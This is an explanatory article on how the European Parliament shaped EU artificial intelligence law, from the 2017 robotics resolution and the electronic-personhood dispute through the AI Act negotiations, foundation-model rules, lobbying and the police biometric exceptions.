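# The European Parliament and the shaping of EU artificial intelligence law

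## How the Parliament takes part in EU lawmaking, and what it asked for before the AI Act

The European Parliament is the directly elected chamber of the European Union. Its 720 members (MEPs) share the power to pass most EU laws with the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states' governments. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may propose a law. Parliament and the Council then amend the proposal, and it becomes law once both have adopted the same text.

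Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament ask the Commission to propose legislation. The Parliament makes the request through a legislative-initiative resolution, which needs the support of a majority of all its members, including those absent. An ordinary resolution, which states a view, needs only a majority of the votes cast. The Commission may refuse a request but must give reasons, and it does not have to follow the content MEPs wanted. Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission president in 2019, promised to answer such requests with a legislative act.

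When a proposal arrives, a committee appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's amendments and later negotiates on its behalf. The other political groups, which are alliances of like-minded MEPs from different countries, each name a shadow rapporteur to follow the proposal. The most important groups here are the centre-right EPP, the centre-left S&D, the liberal Renew and the Greens. The Parliament adopts its amended text as its negotiating position. Its negotiators then meet those of the Council and the Commission in closed meetings, called trilogues, to agree on one version.

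The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk systems if they meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. A system is high-risk either because of its use (Annex III names recruitment and exam grading, among others) or because it belongs to a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I). Chatbots and deepfakes must be disclosed as such, and most other systems are subject to hardly any obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks. Most obligations fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it.

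### The robotics resolution of 2017

The Parliament first asked for a law on AI four years before the Commission proposed one. Its legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics in January 2015, and the group had met ten times by September 2016 (Mańko, *New laws needed for robots*, 2017). Mady Delvaux, an S&D member from Luxembourg, was rapporteur. Her text became the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a request under Article 225 for a directive.

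People harmed by a robot that learns from experience could struggle to get compensation under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products. The directive required an injured person to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. Such a robot may do harm even if it had no defect when it left the factory, and its maker may have been unable to foresee the harm. MEPs asked for new rules but left the Commission to choose between strict liability and what they called a risk management approach. Under strict liability, a victim would need to prove only the damage and its link to the robot's harmful functioning. The risk management approach would place liability on the person able to minimise the risk, even if that person had not been careless.

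Under either rule, MEPs wanted a scheme similar to motor insurance. Producers or owners would insure their robots, and a fund would pay where a robot was uninsured. Advanced robots would go on an EU register, and anyone dealing with a robot could use its registration number to look up its fund, the contributors and the limits on liability for property damage. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund might get limited liability in return. MEPs also asked the Commission to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI, which would provide technical and ethical expertise and might run the register.

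It is hard to tell how firmly the Parliament wanted compulsory insurance. The body of the resolution lists it as an option to study for certain categories of robot, while the annex states that such a scheme should exist. EUbusiness's *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017) reported that the insurers' federation, Insurance Europe, objected on the day of the vote to what it called a blanket scheme.

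Paragraph 59 gives six options for the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider". The last, which drew nearly all the attention, is "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run". Under this option, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The option also includes "possibly applying electronic personality" to robots that take autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

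### The dispute over electronic persons

Supporters of legal personhood for robots compared them to companies, which can sign contracts, hold money and be sued, though nobody thinks they are alive. In *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, Delcker (2018) reported the argument of Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan. She said the present model, in which the manufacturer or owner pays, stops working once an algorithm takes its own decisions, so the law should give robots a personality "like companies have". The robot would carry its own insurance and pay claims from its own assets. The other five options already provided much of this, since a numbered robot with a dedicated fund is much like a company. Personhood would also have allowed people to sue the robot itself.

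The best-argued objection to electronic personhood came from *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study commissioned by the Parliament's own legal affairs committee. It rejected the comparison between robots and companies, because a company can act in law only through the human beings who represent it. If a human also represents the robot, Nevejans reasoned, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing, since the law could address that human directly. If no human does, a machine without consciousness or will would have to act in law by itself, which she thought impossible for a long time to come. In either case, she argued, insurance and a compensation fund would serve victims better. She added that legal persons have rights as well as duties, and asked whether a care robot could demand a salary or a robot in a hostile environment could refuse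 to cross dangerous ground.

Nevejans was writing about the draft of May 2016, and the adopted text answers several of her objections. The draft proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations"; the final version keeps only the duty to make good damage and postpones the whole idea to "the long run". The draft would also have reduced other parties' responsibility as a robot's autonomy grew. MEPs reversed this, so that a trainer's responsibility increases with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training, and added that for the present a human must be responsible. Her questions about salaries and dignity are therefore weaker objections to the resolution than to the draft, but her argument about the human behind the robot still applies in full.

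She returned to it in spring 2018 as the driving force behind an open letter to the Commission. Delcker counted 156 signatories in April, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), by a legal scholar who signed, put the number at 257 by 8 June. The signatories rejected the natural person, the company and the Anglo-Saxon trust as models for a robot's legal status. In UP' Magazine's translation, they objected that the first would give robots human rights and that the second presupposes people who represent and direct the company. Euronews (2018) quoted their view that the Parliament's picture of robots was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements".

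Some critics suspected that the proposal was meant to protect manufacturers. Nevejans told Delcker that personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers", and the roboticist Noel Sharkey called the proposal a slimy way for manufacturers to escape that responsibility. The resolution gives this suspicion some support, because it considers limited liability for those who pay into a fund. But it also rules out restricting damages for harm other than to property merely because a robot caused it. A manufacturer could therefore have hoped to limit what it paid for a wrecked car, but not for an injured pedestrian.

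Delvaux answered that the experts had read only part of her report. Hansens reports in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she pointed out that MEPs had asked for a study of the status, not for its creation, and said she preferred the risk management approach herself. She told Delcker that she wanted to start a public debate, which might well conclude that the status was a bad idea. Therese Comodini Cachia, the EPP's shadow rapporteur, had made a similar argument on the day of the vote. In EPP Group's *AI* (2017), she said, "Robots are not humans and never will be", and called for an examination of every legal route to compensation.

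This reading of paragraph 59 is right, but it does not answer the objection that the option was too confused to be worth studying. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, thought both camps had confused the question of whether an artificial agent should be a legal person with the question of whether the law should recognise its commercial agreements. Roman law treated slaves as things but still let them do business that created rights and obligations for others. By analogy, the law could recognise an artificial agent's commercial agreements without making it a person. Whether that is useful is a practical question to settle by experiment.

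### The vote and the Commission's answer

Sources give two different counts of the final vote. The press release that the European Parliament (2017) issued on the day gives 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, as does Agence Europe's news report, *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income provided for in robotics report*. The Parliament's procedure database entry, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451–138–20. The tracking site Parltrack repeats both the database's figure and its wording, so it adds no independent support. The count from the day is more credible. By that count, the resolution received only 20 votes more than the 376 that Article 225 required when the Parliament had 751 seats. Delvaux was still unhappy with the result because MEPs had rejected a passage on a universal basic income. She blamed a "coalition of the right" that she said had refused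 an open debate.

The Commission never proposed the directive. MEPs had already heard in the plenary debate that existing EU legislation on machinery, product safety and aviation applied to robots, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. In May 2017 the Commission responded with a paper announcing work on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding, according to the National Law Review. Its AI strategy of April 2018 promised ethical guidelines and guidance on the 1985 directive. Pagallo noted that the strategy left out electronic personhood. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, regretted in *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018) that the strategy contained no clear commitment to update the liability rules. In November 2019 a Commission expert group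 on liability found legal personality for autonomous systems unnecessary. The Parliament came to agree, and its draft liability law of October 2020 opens by stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

### Later requests, 2018 to 2021

The robotics resolution had at least put AI on the Parliament's agenda, and the Parliament made further requests almost every year. Most were ordinary resolutions, including the European Parliament's *A comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), but the ethics and civil liability resolutions of October 2020 used Article 225.

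| Date | Request | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2018 | An international ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | 566–47–73 | No treaty before the AI Act; exclusion from the European Defence Fund in 2021 |
| 12 February 2019 | An industrial policy for AI and robotics, with regular checks on existing law | 572–45–54 | Commission White Paper on AI, February 2020 |
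| 20 October 2020 | Ethics: a regulation, with draft text | 559–44–88 | AI Act proposal, April 2021, in part |
| 20 October 2020 | Civil liability: a regulation, with draft text | 626–25–40 | A narrower AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022 and later withdrawn |
| 20 October 2020 | Intellectual property: protection for human creators, no legal personality for AI | 612–66–19 | No separate law; some copyright duties in the final AI Act |
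| 20 January 2021 | Military and public uses: human control over weapons and over important public decisions | 364–274–52 | Military systems outside the AI Act |
| 19 May 2021 | Education and culture: high-risk status for AI in education | Passed | Commission proposal of April 2021 already covered admissions and exams |
| 6 October 2021 | Policing: a ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces | 377–248–62 | A central demand in the AI Act negotiations |

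Large majorities backed the Parliament's requests from 2018 to 2020, including its request for a ban on autonomous weapons. The votes in January 2021 on military and public uses of AI, and in October 2021 on its use in policing, were much closer.

The Parliament obtained part of what it asked for on weapons through EU spending law. It cannot conclude treaties, and the member states run their own defence policies, but it legislates jointly with the Council on EU spending programmes. The regulation that set up the European Defence Fund in 2021 excludes funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of human targets. Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures remain eligible. The exclusion applies only to the Fund, so a government may still develop such weapons with its own money.

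### The two draft laws of October 2020

In October 2020 MEPs attached complete draft regulations to their requests, so that the Commission had articles to accept or reject.

Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, wrote the liability text. It placed liability on the operator, whoever controls the risk of running an AI system and benefits from its operation. The operator of a high-risk system would have had to carry insurance and would have been strictly liable, even if it proved that it had taken care. For any other system, the law would have presumed the operator to be at fault until the operator proved otherwise. The text capped compensation under strict liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that caused economic loss. The text settled the choice that the 2017 resolution had left open, but it also accepted limits on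 damages for injury, which MEPs had not wanted in 2017.

The ethics text came from Iban García del Blanco, a Spanish S&D member. Its draft regulation set general principles for all AI and detailed obligations only for high-risk technologies, which an annex listed by sector and use. The list included recruitment, student assessment, lending, medical treatment, automated driving and autonomous military systems. High-risk systems would have to allow full human oversight at any time, avoid bias, and meet duties on social responsibility, gender equality and environmental sustainability. National supervisory authorities would assess compliance and issue a European certificate of ethical compliance. The regulation would also give people harmed by a breach a right to redress and protect those who reported one.

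Six months later, in April 2021, the Commission proposed the AI Act. Like the regulation Parliament had requested, it would apply directly and placed its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. It required human oversight, documentation and an assessment before a system reached the market, and national authorities would enforce the rules. It also included an EU database of high-risk systems, which loosely resembled the robot register Parliament had called for in 2017. The Commission's explanatory memorandum refers to the ethics resolution and to von der Leyen's promise on Article 225 requests.

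The Commission's proposal left out much of what the Parliament had asked for, including general principles for all AI, a right to redress, protection for people who report breaches, and a duty concerning gender equality. It covered environmental sustainability only as a subject for voluntary codes of conduct. Instead of a public certificate of ethics, it used the CE mark already found on toys and machinery, which most providers of high-risk systems could affix after checking their own compliance. The proposal excluded military systems and left liability for a separate proposal.

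The Commission went further than the Parliament had asked in one respect, by proposing a list of banned practices. García del Blanco's draft contained no such list, and it would have let public authorities use remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, for purposes of substantial public interest. The Commission proposed outright bans on certain kinds of manipulation and on social scoring by public authorities, and a ban with exceptions on live biometric identification by police in public places. MEPs later fought hard to widen these bans.

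The resemblance does not prove that the Commission copied the Parliament. Von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in July 2019, before she took office, and the White Paper of February 2020 already proposed to single out high-risk applications by sector and use, eight months before MEPs voted on the same method. *AI and Democracy*, a study of the Parliament's committee reports and the legislative file, credits MEPs with placing the Act in an ethical and human-centred framework, but part of that framework was already in the ethics guidelines that the Commission's own expert group published in April 2019. The Parliament can fairly claim that it had asked for binding rules since 2017 and that by 2020 a large majority of MEPs supported a detailed text. The Commission could therefore expect them to support a regulation of this type.

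### The AIDA committee

While the October texts were still in committee, the Parliament set up a special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age, known as AIDA. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew, chaired it from 2020, and Voss was rapporteur. As a special committee, AIDA could not amend legislation, but it held hearings and wrote a report, which the Parliament adopted in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

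The report sets out a roadmap for AI up to 2030 and has a different emphasis from the ethics resolution. The committee warned that the EU had fallen behind in global technology competition. It called for investment, skills, computing infrastructure and a working single market for data, and argued that lawmakers should regulate particular uses of AI in proportion to their risk, rather than the technology itself. The report came a year too late to serve as a request for a law, since the AI Act was already before the Parliament. Its value was more practical, because the committee had given a group of MEPs from all sides nearly two years to study the subject, and Tudorache was by then one of the Act's two rapporteurs. MEPs could also draw on the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), their in-house research staff, and on STOA, a panel of MEPs that commissions studies on science and technology.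 STOA had supplied a study on the ethics of robotics for the 2017 resolution.

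## How the Parliament agreed its position on the AI Act, 2021 to 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, but MEPs did not adopt their negotiating position until June 2023. An argument over which committee should lead took up the first seven months.

### The dispute over the lead committee

The lead committee writes the text that goes to the plenary, while other committees can usually offer only opinions, which the lead committee may ignore. The Parliament first referred the AI Act to its committee on the internal market and consumer protection, which suited a proposal the Commission had drafted largely as a product-safety law. That committee named Brando Benifei, an Italian S&D member, as rapporteur. By mid-October, several other committees were objecting to its sole leadership, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021), and a proposed solution seemed to have restarted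 the dispute. In a progress report that November, the Council of the EU noted that the Parliament had still not made its final decision.

The civil liberties committee had a claim to work on the Act because it would regulate how police and border guards use AI. The legal affairs committee also had a claim because it had produced the 2017 robotics resolution and both draft laws of October 2020.

On 1 December 2021 the chairs of the political groups split the lead between the internal market and civil liberties committees, Table.Media reported. The legal affairs committee kept exclusive powers over a few articles, on transparency, human oversight and codes of conduct. Axel Voss of the EPP, who had wanted his own committee to lead, was "somewhat unhappy with the result", according to *Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter from eco, the German internet industry association. Four more committees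 (industry, environment, culture and transport) could submit opinions, taking the number involved to seven.

The two lead committees held their first joint meeting on 25 January 2022, nine months after the proposal. The Council settled its position late that year, about six months before the Parliament did. Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (October 2022) cited the dispute over the AI Act as an example of what MEPs wanted to avoid in future, but another broke out over the amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in 2025. It ended with the same joint lead (Bertuzzi, *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*, 2025).

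Joint leadership also helped the text reach the plenary with broad support, because MEPs who thought of AI as a product and MEPs who thought of it as a threat to rights had to agree in committee. The delay had an unplanned benefit too. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council had nearly finished its position, but the Parliament could still add an article.

### The negotiators and their disagreements

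Benifei worked with Dragoș Tudorache of Renew, the chair of AIDA, who was rapporteur for the civil liberties committee. Their public aims differed only in emphasis. In the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Benifei argued that safe systems which respect rights would win citizens' trust and so encourage them to use AI. Tudorache spoke of balancing fundamental rights against Europe's competitiveness.

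The main shadow rapporteurs were Deirdre Clune and Voss for the EPP, Petar Vitanov for the S&D, Svenja Hahn for Renew, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky for the Greens, Kosma Złotowski for the conservative ECR and Kateřina Konečná for the Left. The minutes of the first joint meeting list all of them among the first speakers after the rapporteurs (European Parliament, 2022).

Voss also wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion, which the committee adopted on 5 September 2022 by 17 votes to one. The committee proposed exceptions for research and for systems that businesses sell to other businesses, and sought to clarify who was responsible for what so that firms would not face duplicate duties, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). Losing the lead hurt Voss less than it hurt his committee,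 because he could still argue for the EPP's views in the shadow rapporteurs' meetings, whatever the lead committees did with the opinion.

Most of the disagreements were about how much protection to demand and how much it would cost European firms. The political groups disagreed about the definition of AI, which determines how much software the law covers. The rapporteurs began with the broadest possible definition, and critics, mainly on the right, wanted a narrower one. By early 2023 the groups had agreed on a compromise that dropped the Commission's list of programming techniques, aligned the definition with the work of international organisations and distinguished AI from simpler software. They remained divided over police use of biometric identification until the final vote.

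### From the draft report to the plenary

Benifei and Tudorache published their 161-page draft report on 20 April 2022. It lengthened the list of high-risk uses, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*, and placed more duties on deployers. In *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch particularly welcomed the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them.

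The deadline for MEPs to table amendments was extended to 1 June. Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) put the total at more than 3,300. This probably includes about 300 from the draft report, because the numbering of the MEPs' amendments appears to continue from the rapporteurs' own. Parltrack lists 361 under Tudorache's name, so even a rapporteur sought further changes after his own draft.

Because a committee cannot sensibly vote on thousands of competing amendments one at a time, the rapporteurs and their staff group them by article and draft a single text, called a compromise amendment, that borrows from several of them. They negotiate the wording with the shadow rapporteurs, first through advisers and then in person on the points still open. If the committee adopts the compromise, the amendments it covers lapse. The lead committees were discussing such compromises by 26 October 2022,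 with nine files of amendments before them. A Commission official took part in that discussion.

The committees had planned to vote on 26 April 2023, but Agence Europe's *'AI Act', MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* gave as one complication that the technology was changing as they worked. In late April the groups reached a political deal. An MEP told the news site Euractiv that under the deal every group would have to support the compromise and none could table alternatives, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act* (2023). On 11 May the two committees adopted the text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions.

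The deal did not hold completely. The four main groups disagreed over biometric identification, on which the EPP had kept some freedom to table amendments, according to a Euractiv report relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The plenary nevertheless adopted the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) noted that the plenary had not changed the committees' version. About 80% of those voting were in favour, almost the same share as in committee. The minutes, European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), record that Tudorache then asked the plenary to send the file back to committee for negotiations. This procedure lets the Parliament negotiate with the Council before completing its first reading. The first trilogue took place that evening.

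### Article 28b, on foundation models

The Commission's list of high-risk uses worked badly for large language models, because the same model can screen job applicants, write poems or summarise a contract, and its developer may not know which of these a customer will use it for.

The Parliament's answer was Article 28b, which had no counterpart in the Commission's proposal. It covered "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. In the adopted text, which the European Parliament (2024) later published in the Official Journal, a provider had to do the following before releasing such a model:

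- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document those that remained
- use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks on their sources and possible biases
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them throughout development
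- apply standards for saving energy, once these existed, and make the model's consumption measurable
- write documentation and instructions for firms building on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years
- set up a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, such as those behind chatbots and image generators, also had to follow the Act's rule on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

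MEPs could instead have put these models on the high-risk list. The Council had chosen a similar approach, treating a general-purpose system as high-risk if someone could use it for a high-risk purpose. Haataja and Bryson (2023), in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, pointed out that this would cover every system that is truly general-purpose. They preferred the Parliament's solution, under which a firm that adapts a general system for recruitment, for example, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties.

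MEPs explained the new duties on foundation model developers in the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. Firms that build on a foundation model have no control over how its developer made it, and little bargaining power to demand information. If all the duties fell on these firms, they would have to vouch for models they could not inspect. The usual checks for high-risk systems did not suit foundation models either, because expertise in assessing them was lacking and outside auditors were still working out their methods. MEPs wrote that the new duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems".

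Fessenko (2023), in *The Evolution of the Draft European Union AI Act*, observed that the duties for foundation models on design, data, risk and quality management resembled those for high-risk systems. The provision set no threshold for size or computing power, so a small developer would have had the same duties as OpenAI. It also applied to models released under open-source licences, although the European Parliament's press release on the committee vote, *AI Act*, advertised an exemption for open-source components. The text contains no ban on foundation models, and Haataja and Bryson rejected some commentators' claims that the Parliament would impose one.

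Haataja and Bryson argued in the article's favour that the risks of a general-purpose system depend on its application. If they were right, the article faced a more serious objection. A developer can test whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon, but will struggle to show in advance that it has reduced risks to "democracy and the rule of law" across uses that nobody has yet chosen. A regulator might also have wanted a stricter article. It mentioned the use of independent experts as one suitable method of assessment but did not require it, and much would have depended on standards that did not yet exist.

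On 17 April 2023, shortly before the April deal, a dozen MEPs working on the Act, led by Tudorache, published an open letter. They asked von der Leyen and the US president, Joe Biden, to convene a world summit on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI, and promised rules for foundation models in the AI Act. They were responding to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, which in March had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The MEPs found parts of that appeal alarmist but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had spoken at the committees' hearing in March 2022. Britain hosted an AI summit in November 2023, though on its own initiative.

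### Lobbying and its effect

Since 2019, MEPs in key positions, including rapporteurs, have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying, calculated in November 2023 that 66% of the meetings on AI involving MEPs that year were with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019–2022. It also counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Both sets of 2023 figures include meetings held during the trilogues. The figures don't establish whether any of these meetings led to changes in amendments.

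The lobbyists' aims are better documented. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 replies to the Commission's 2020 public consultation. All types of organisation supported some regulation, but businesses worried less about the dangers of AI and favoured laxer rules than NGOs, research institutes and other respondents did. The gap was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector. These replies went to the Commission before it proposed the Act, so they are only a guide to what firms later wanted from MEPs.

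Campaigners put their requests to the Parliament in public. In Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022), a coalition compared the 2022 draft report with its nine earlier recommendations, which 123 organisations had signed, and urged MEPs to support the amendments it favoured. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2022) announced that the rapporteurs had embraced many of its key amendments. It may well have persuaded them, but many groups were asking for similar things, and lobby groups have an interest in claiming success.

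It is also unclear how much OpenAI influenced the Parliament's text. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had sent a paper to Commission and Council officials in September 2022, arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. The Parliament's text takes the same view of foundation models, but the reported paper went to the other two institutions, and MEPs had their own reasons for a separate regime. That regime also imposed duties that OpenAI had no obvious wish to take on. At the end of June 2023, more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Renault, warned in another open letter that the Parliament's rules on foundation models would damage Europe's competitiveness. The letter came too late to affect the Parliament's position but in time for the trilogues.

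Some researchers look for lobbying's effects on amendments by interviewing the people involved or comparing position papers with the law by hand, which limits them to a few cases. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, automated the comparison. They collected nearly 49,000 position papers from 2,558 lobbies and used language models to summarise them. They also collected MEPs' plenary speeches and about 89,000 amendments, and had a language model write, for each amendment, the sentence a lobbyist who wanted it might have written. They then measured how closely the lobbies' positions matched the MEPs'. They tested the method on MEPs and lobbies that had retweeted each other, and the best version ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one about 77% of the time.

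Suresh and colleagues do not treat a match as proof of influence, because an MEP and a lobby may already agree. Their data cover the 2014–2019 term, before the AI Act. Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of the Act's amendments, though Parltrack has the records. The method would also need changes before it could be used on the Act, because the language models tended to invent content when an amendment added a whole new article. Suresh and colleagues excluded such amendments, and the same rule would have excluded Article 28b.

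## What the Parliament won and lost in the negotiations with the Council

The Parliament and the Council started negotiating on the evening of the June 2023 plenary vote. MEPs wanted to keep their new bans, the rights they had added for individuals and their rules for foundation models. The governments had unanimously agreed a less strict text in December 2022 and had little room to compromise on policing, borders and national security.

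Both sides were short of time. Spain held the Council presidency, which negotiates for the governments, from July 2023 until Belgium took over in January 2024. European elections were due that June. *AI Act at risk* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, warned that failing to agree at the December meeting could delay the Act considerably or even prevent its adoption.

### Five trilogues

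The negotiators held five political meetings:

- On 14 June, the institutions set out their priorities and told their staff to start work on the whole text.
- On 18 July, they settled some of the less controversial parts and most of the measures to support innovation.
- On 2 and 3 October, they failed to agree on the list of high-risk uses, how to classify systems as high-risk, or the scope of the law.
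- On 24 October, they agreed how to classify high-risk systems, but nothing on foundation models, bans or policing.
- From 6 to 9 December, they settled the rest.

Between meetings, the presidency asked the governments' ambassadors in Brussels what it could concede. The first request on the Parliament's demands, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dates from 10 July. Several more followed under the same title. They document the Council's side of the bargaining well, but there is no comparable record of the Parliament's side.

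Twelve topics were still open when the last session began on Wednesday 6 December. The first sitting lasted 22 hours, according to *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv. Talks resumed on Friday and ended around midnight. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, put the total at 37 hours in *The European AI Act is here!* (Breton, 2023).

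The negotiators dealt with foundation models in the first sitting and then spent much longer on the bans and the exceptions for police. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* published a text that the Council put forward during the session and relayed Euractiv's account of how MEPs split over it. Tudorache, the liberal rapporteur, supported the Council's demands at least part of the time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the S&D group's leader, whose party governed Spain and wanted a successful Council presidency. Benifei, the S&D rapporteur, opposed them. The MEPs eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans.

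### The four texts compared

Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) puts the three negotiating texts side by side. The last column below follows the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) before the Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it. The OECD, in the first row, is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Issue | Commission 2021 | Council 2022 | Parliament 2023 | Final Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
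| Definition of AI | Software built with techniques on a list, including statistics | Systems with some autonomy that use machine learning or logic-based methods | Machine-based systems with varying autonomy; no list of techniques | Similar to the Parliament's, but the system must infer how to produce its output; follows the OECD |
| Banned practices | Some manipulation, social scoring by public authorities, live police biometrics with exceptions | Social scoring by firms too; wider police exceptions | Adds mass collection of face images, emotion recognition, predictive policing and sorting people by sensitive traits; no exceptions for live biometrics | Adds mass collection of face images and narrower versions of the other three; exceptions for live police biometrics |
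| High-risk classification (Annex III) | Every listed use | Listed uses, unless the output is purely accessory to a decision | Listed uses that pose a significant risk | Listed uses, unless one of four exceptions applies |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | None | Nearly all deployers of Annex III systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance |
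| Individual rights and redress | None | Complaint to an authority | Complaint, explanation, collective action, and a right to take the authority to court | Complaint, explanation and collective action |
| AI Office | None; a board of national regulators | None; a board of member states | An independent EU body | An office inside the Commission, plus a board of member states |
| National security | Only military systems excluded | Excluded | Only military systems excluded | Excluded if it is the system's only purpose |
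| Migration and borders | Lie detectors, risk assessments, document checks and asylum decisions are high-risk | Document checks no longer high-risk | Border surveillance and migration forecasts become high-risk; emotion recognition banned | Lie detectors, risk assessments, asylum decisions and identification are high-risk; no ban on emotion recognition |
| Open source | No exemption | No exemption | Components exempt, with exceptions; foundation models covered | Most systems exempt; lighter duties for open models without systemic risk |
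| AI literacy | None | None | Duties for governments, providers and deployers | Duty for providers and deployers to train staff |

The AI Office is a mixed result for the Parliament. MEPs wanted an independent body with its own legal personality, but Commissioner Thierry Breton announced an office "in my services". However, the office MEPs proposed would mainly have coordinated national authorities, whereas the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models through the AI Office.

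### Biometric identification

The Commission's proposed ban on live biometric identification by police had exceptions for finding victims, preventing imminent threats and tracking down suspects. The Council widened the exceptions, for instance to cover threats to critical infrastructure. MEPs deleted all of them and extended the ban to everyone, including private firms. They would have allowed searches of recorded footage only with a judge's authorisation and in connection with a serious crime already committed.

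In the June plenary, the EPP tried to restore exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and identifying suspects in serious crimes. The plenary rejected its amendments, so the Parliament's negotiators entered the trilogues with a mandate for a full ban. France in particular wanted to use AI to fight crime and terrorism and, according to Green European Journal, pressed the Parliament hard to soften its position.

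On 24 November the Spanish presidency told the ambassadors which of the Parliament's new bans it was willing to accept. According to the Council of the EU note, it would accept the ban on mass collection of face images and limited versions of the bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing and sorting people by sensitive traits. It proposed classifying the practices it refused to ban as high-risk. It offered safeguards for live identification but no full ban.

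The final Act lets police use live identification in public places for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a foreseeable terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in one of 16 types of crime, where the maximum sentence is at least four years.

These are much the same exceptions that the plenary had refused the EPP in June. MEPs did obtain tighter conditions. The Council's text in the last session listed 19 types of crime, but computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods were later removed. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get authorisation before they use it. In an emergency they may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours, compared with 48 in the Council's text.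 However, an independent administrative authority may give the authorisation, while the Council's text had required a judge. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions.

Bertuzzi pointed out that without rules for recordings, police could get around the limits on live identification by recording a crowd for a minute and then searching the footage. When the European Parliament announced the deal, it wrote that police could search recordings only for people suspected or convicted of a "serious crime". Henning warned in December that officials would still decide some matters while drafting the text, and the final Act gave the Parliament less than it had announced. It allows such searches for any criminal offence, and police do not need authorisation when they first identify a potential suspect from facts linked to the offence.

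The other bans also have limits. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not police or border guards, and it allows medical and safety uses, such as a system that detects when a driver is falling asleep. Predictive policing is illegal if it relies solely on profiling a person or on their personality traits, but police may use software to predict where crimes will happen. The Council had wanted to let police sort people by race, religion or political opinion when this was linked to a specific crime. The final Act bans inferring such traits from biometric data, but a clause on law enforcement permits some police use.

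### General-purpose models

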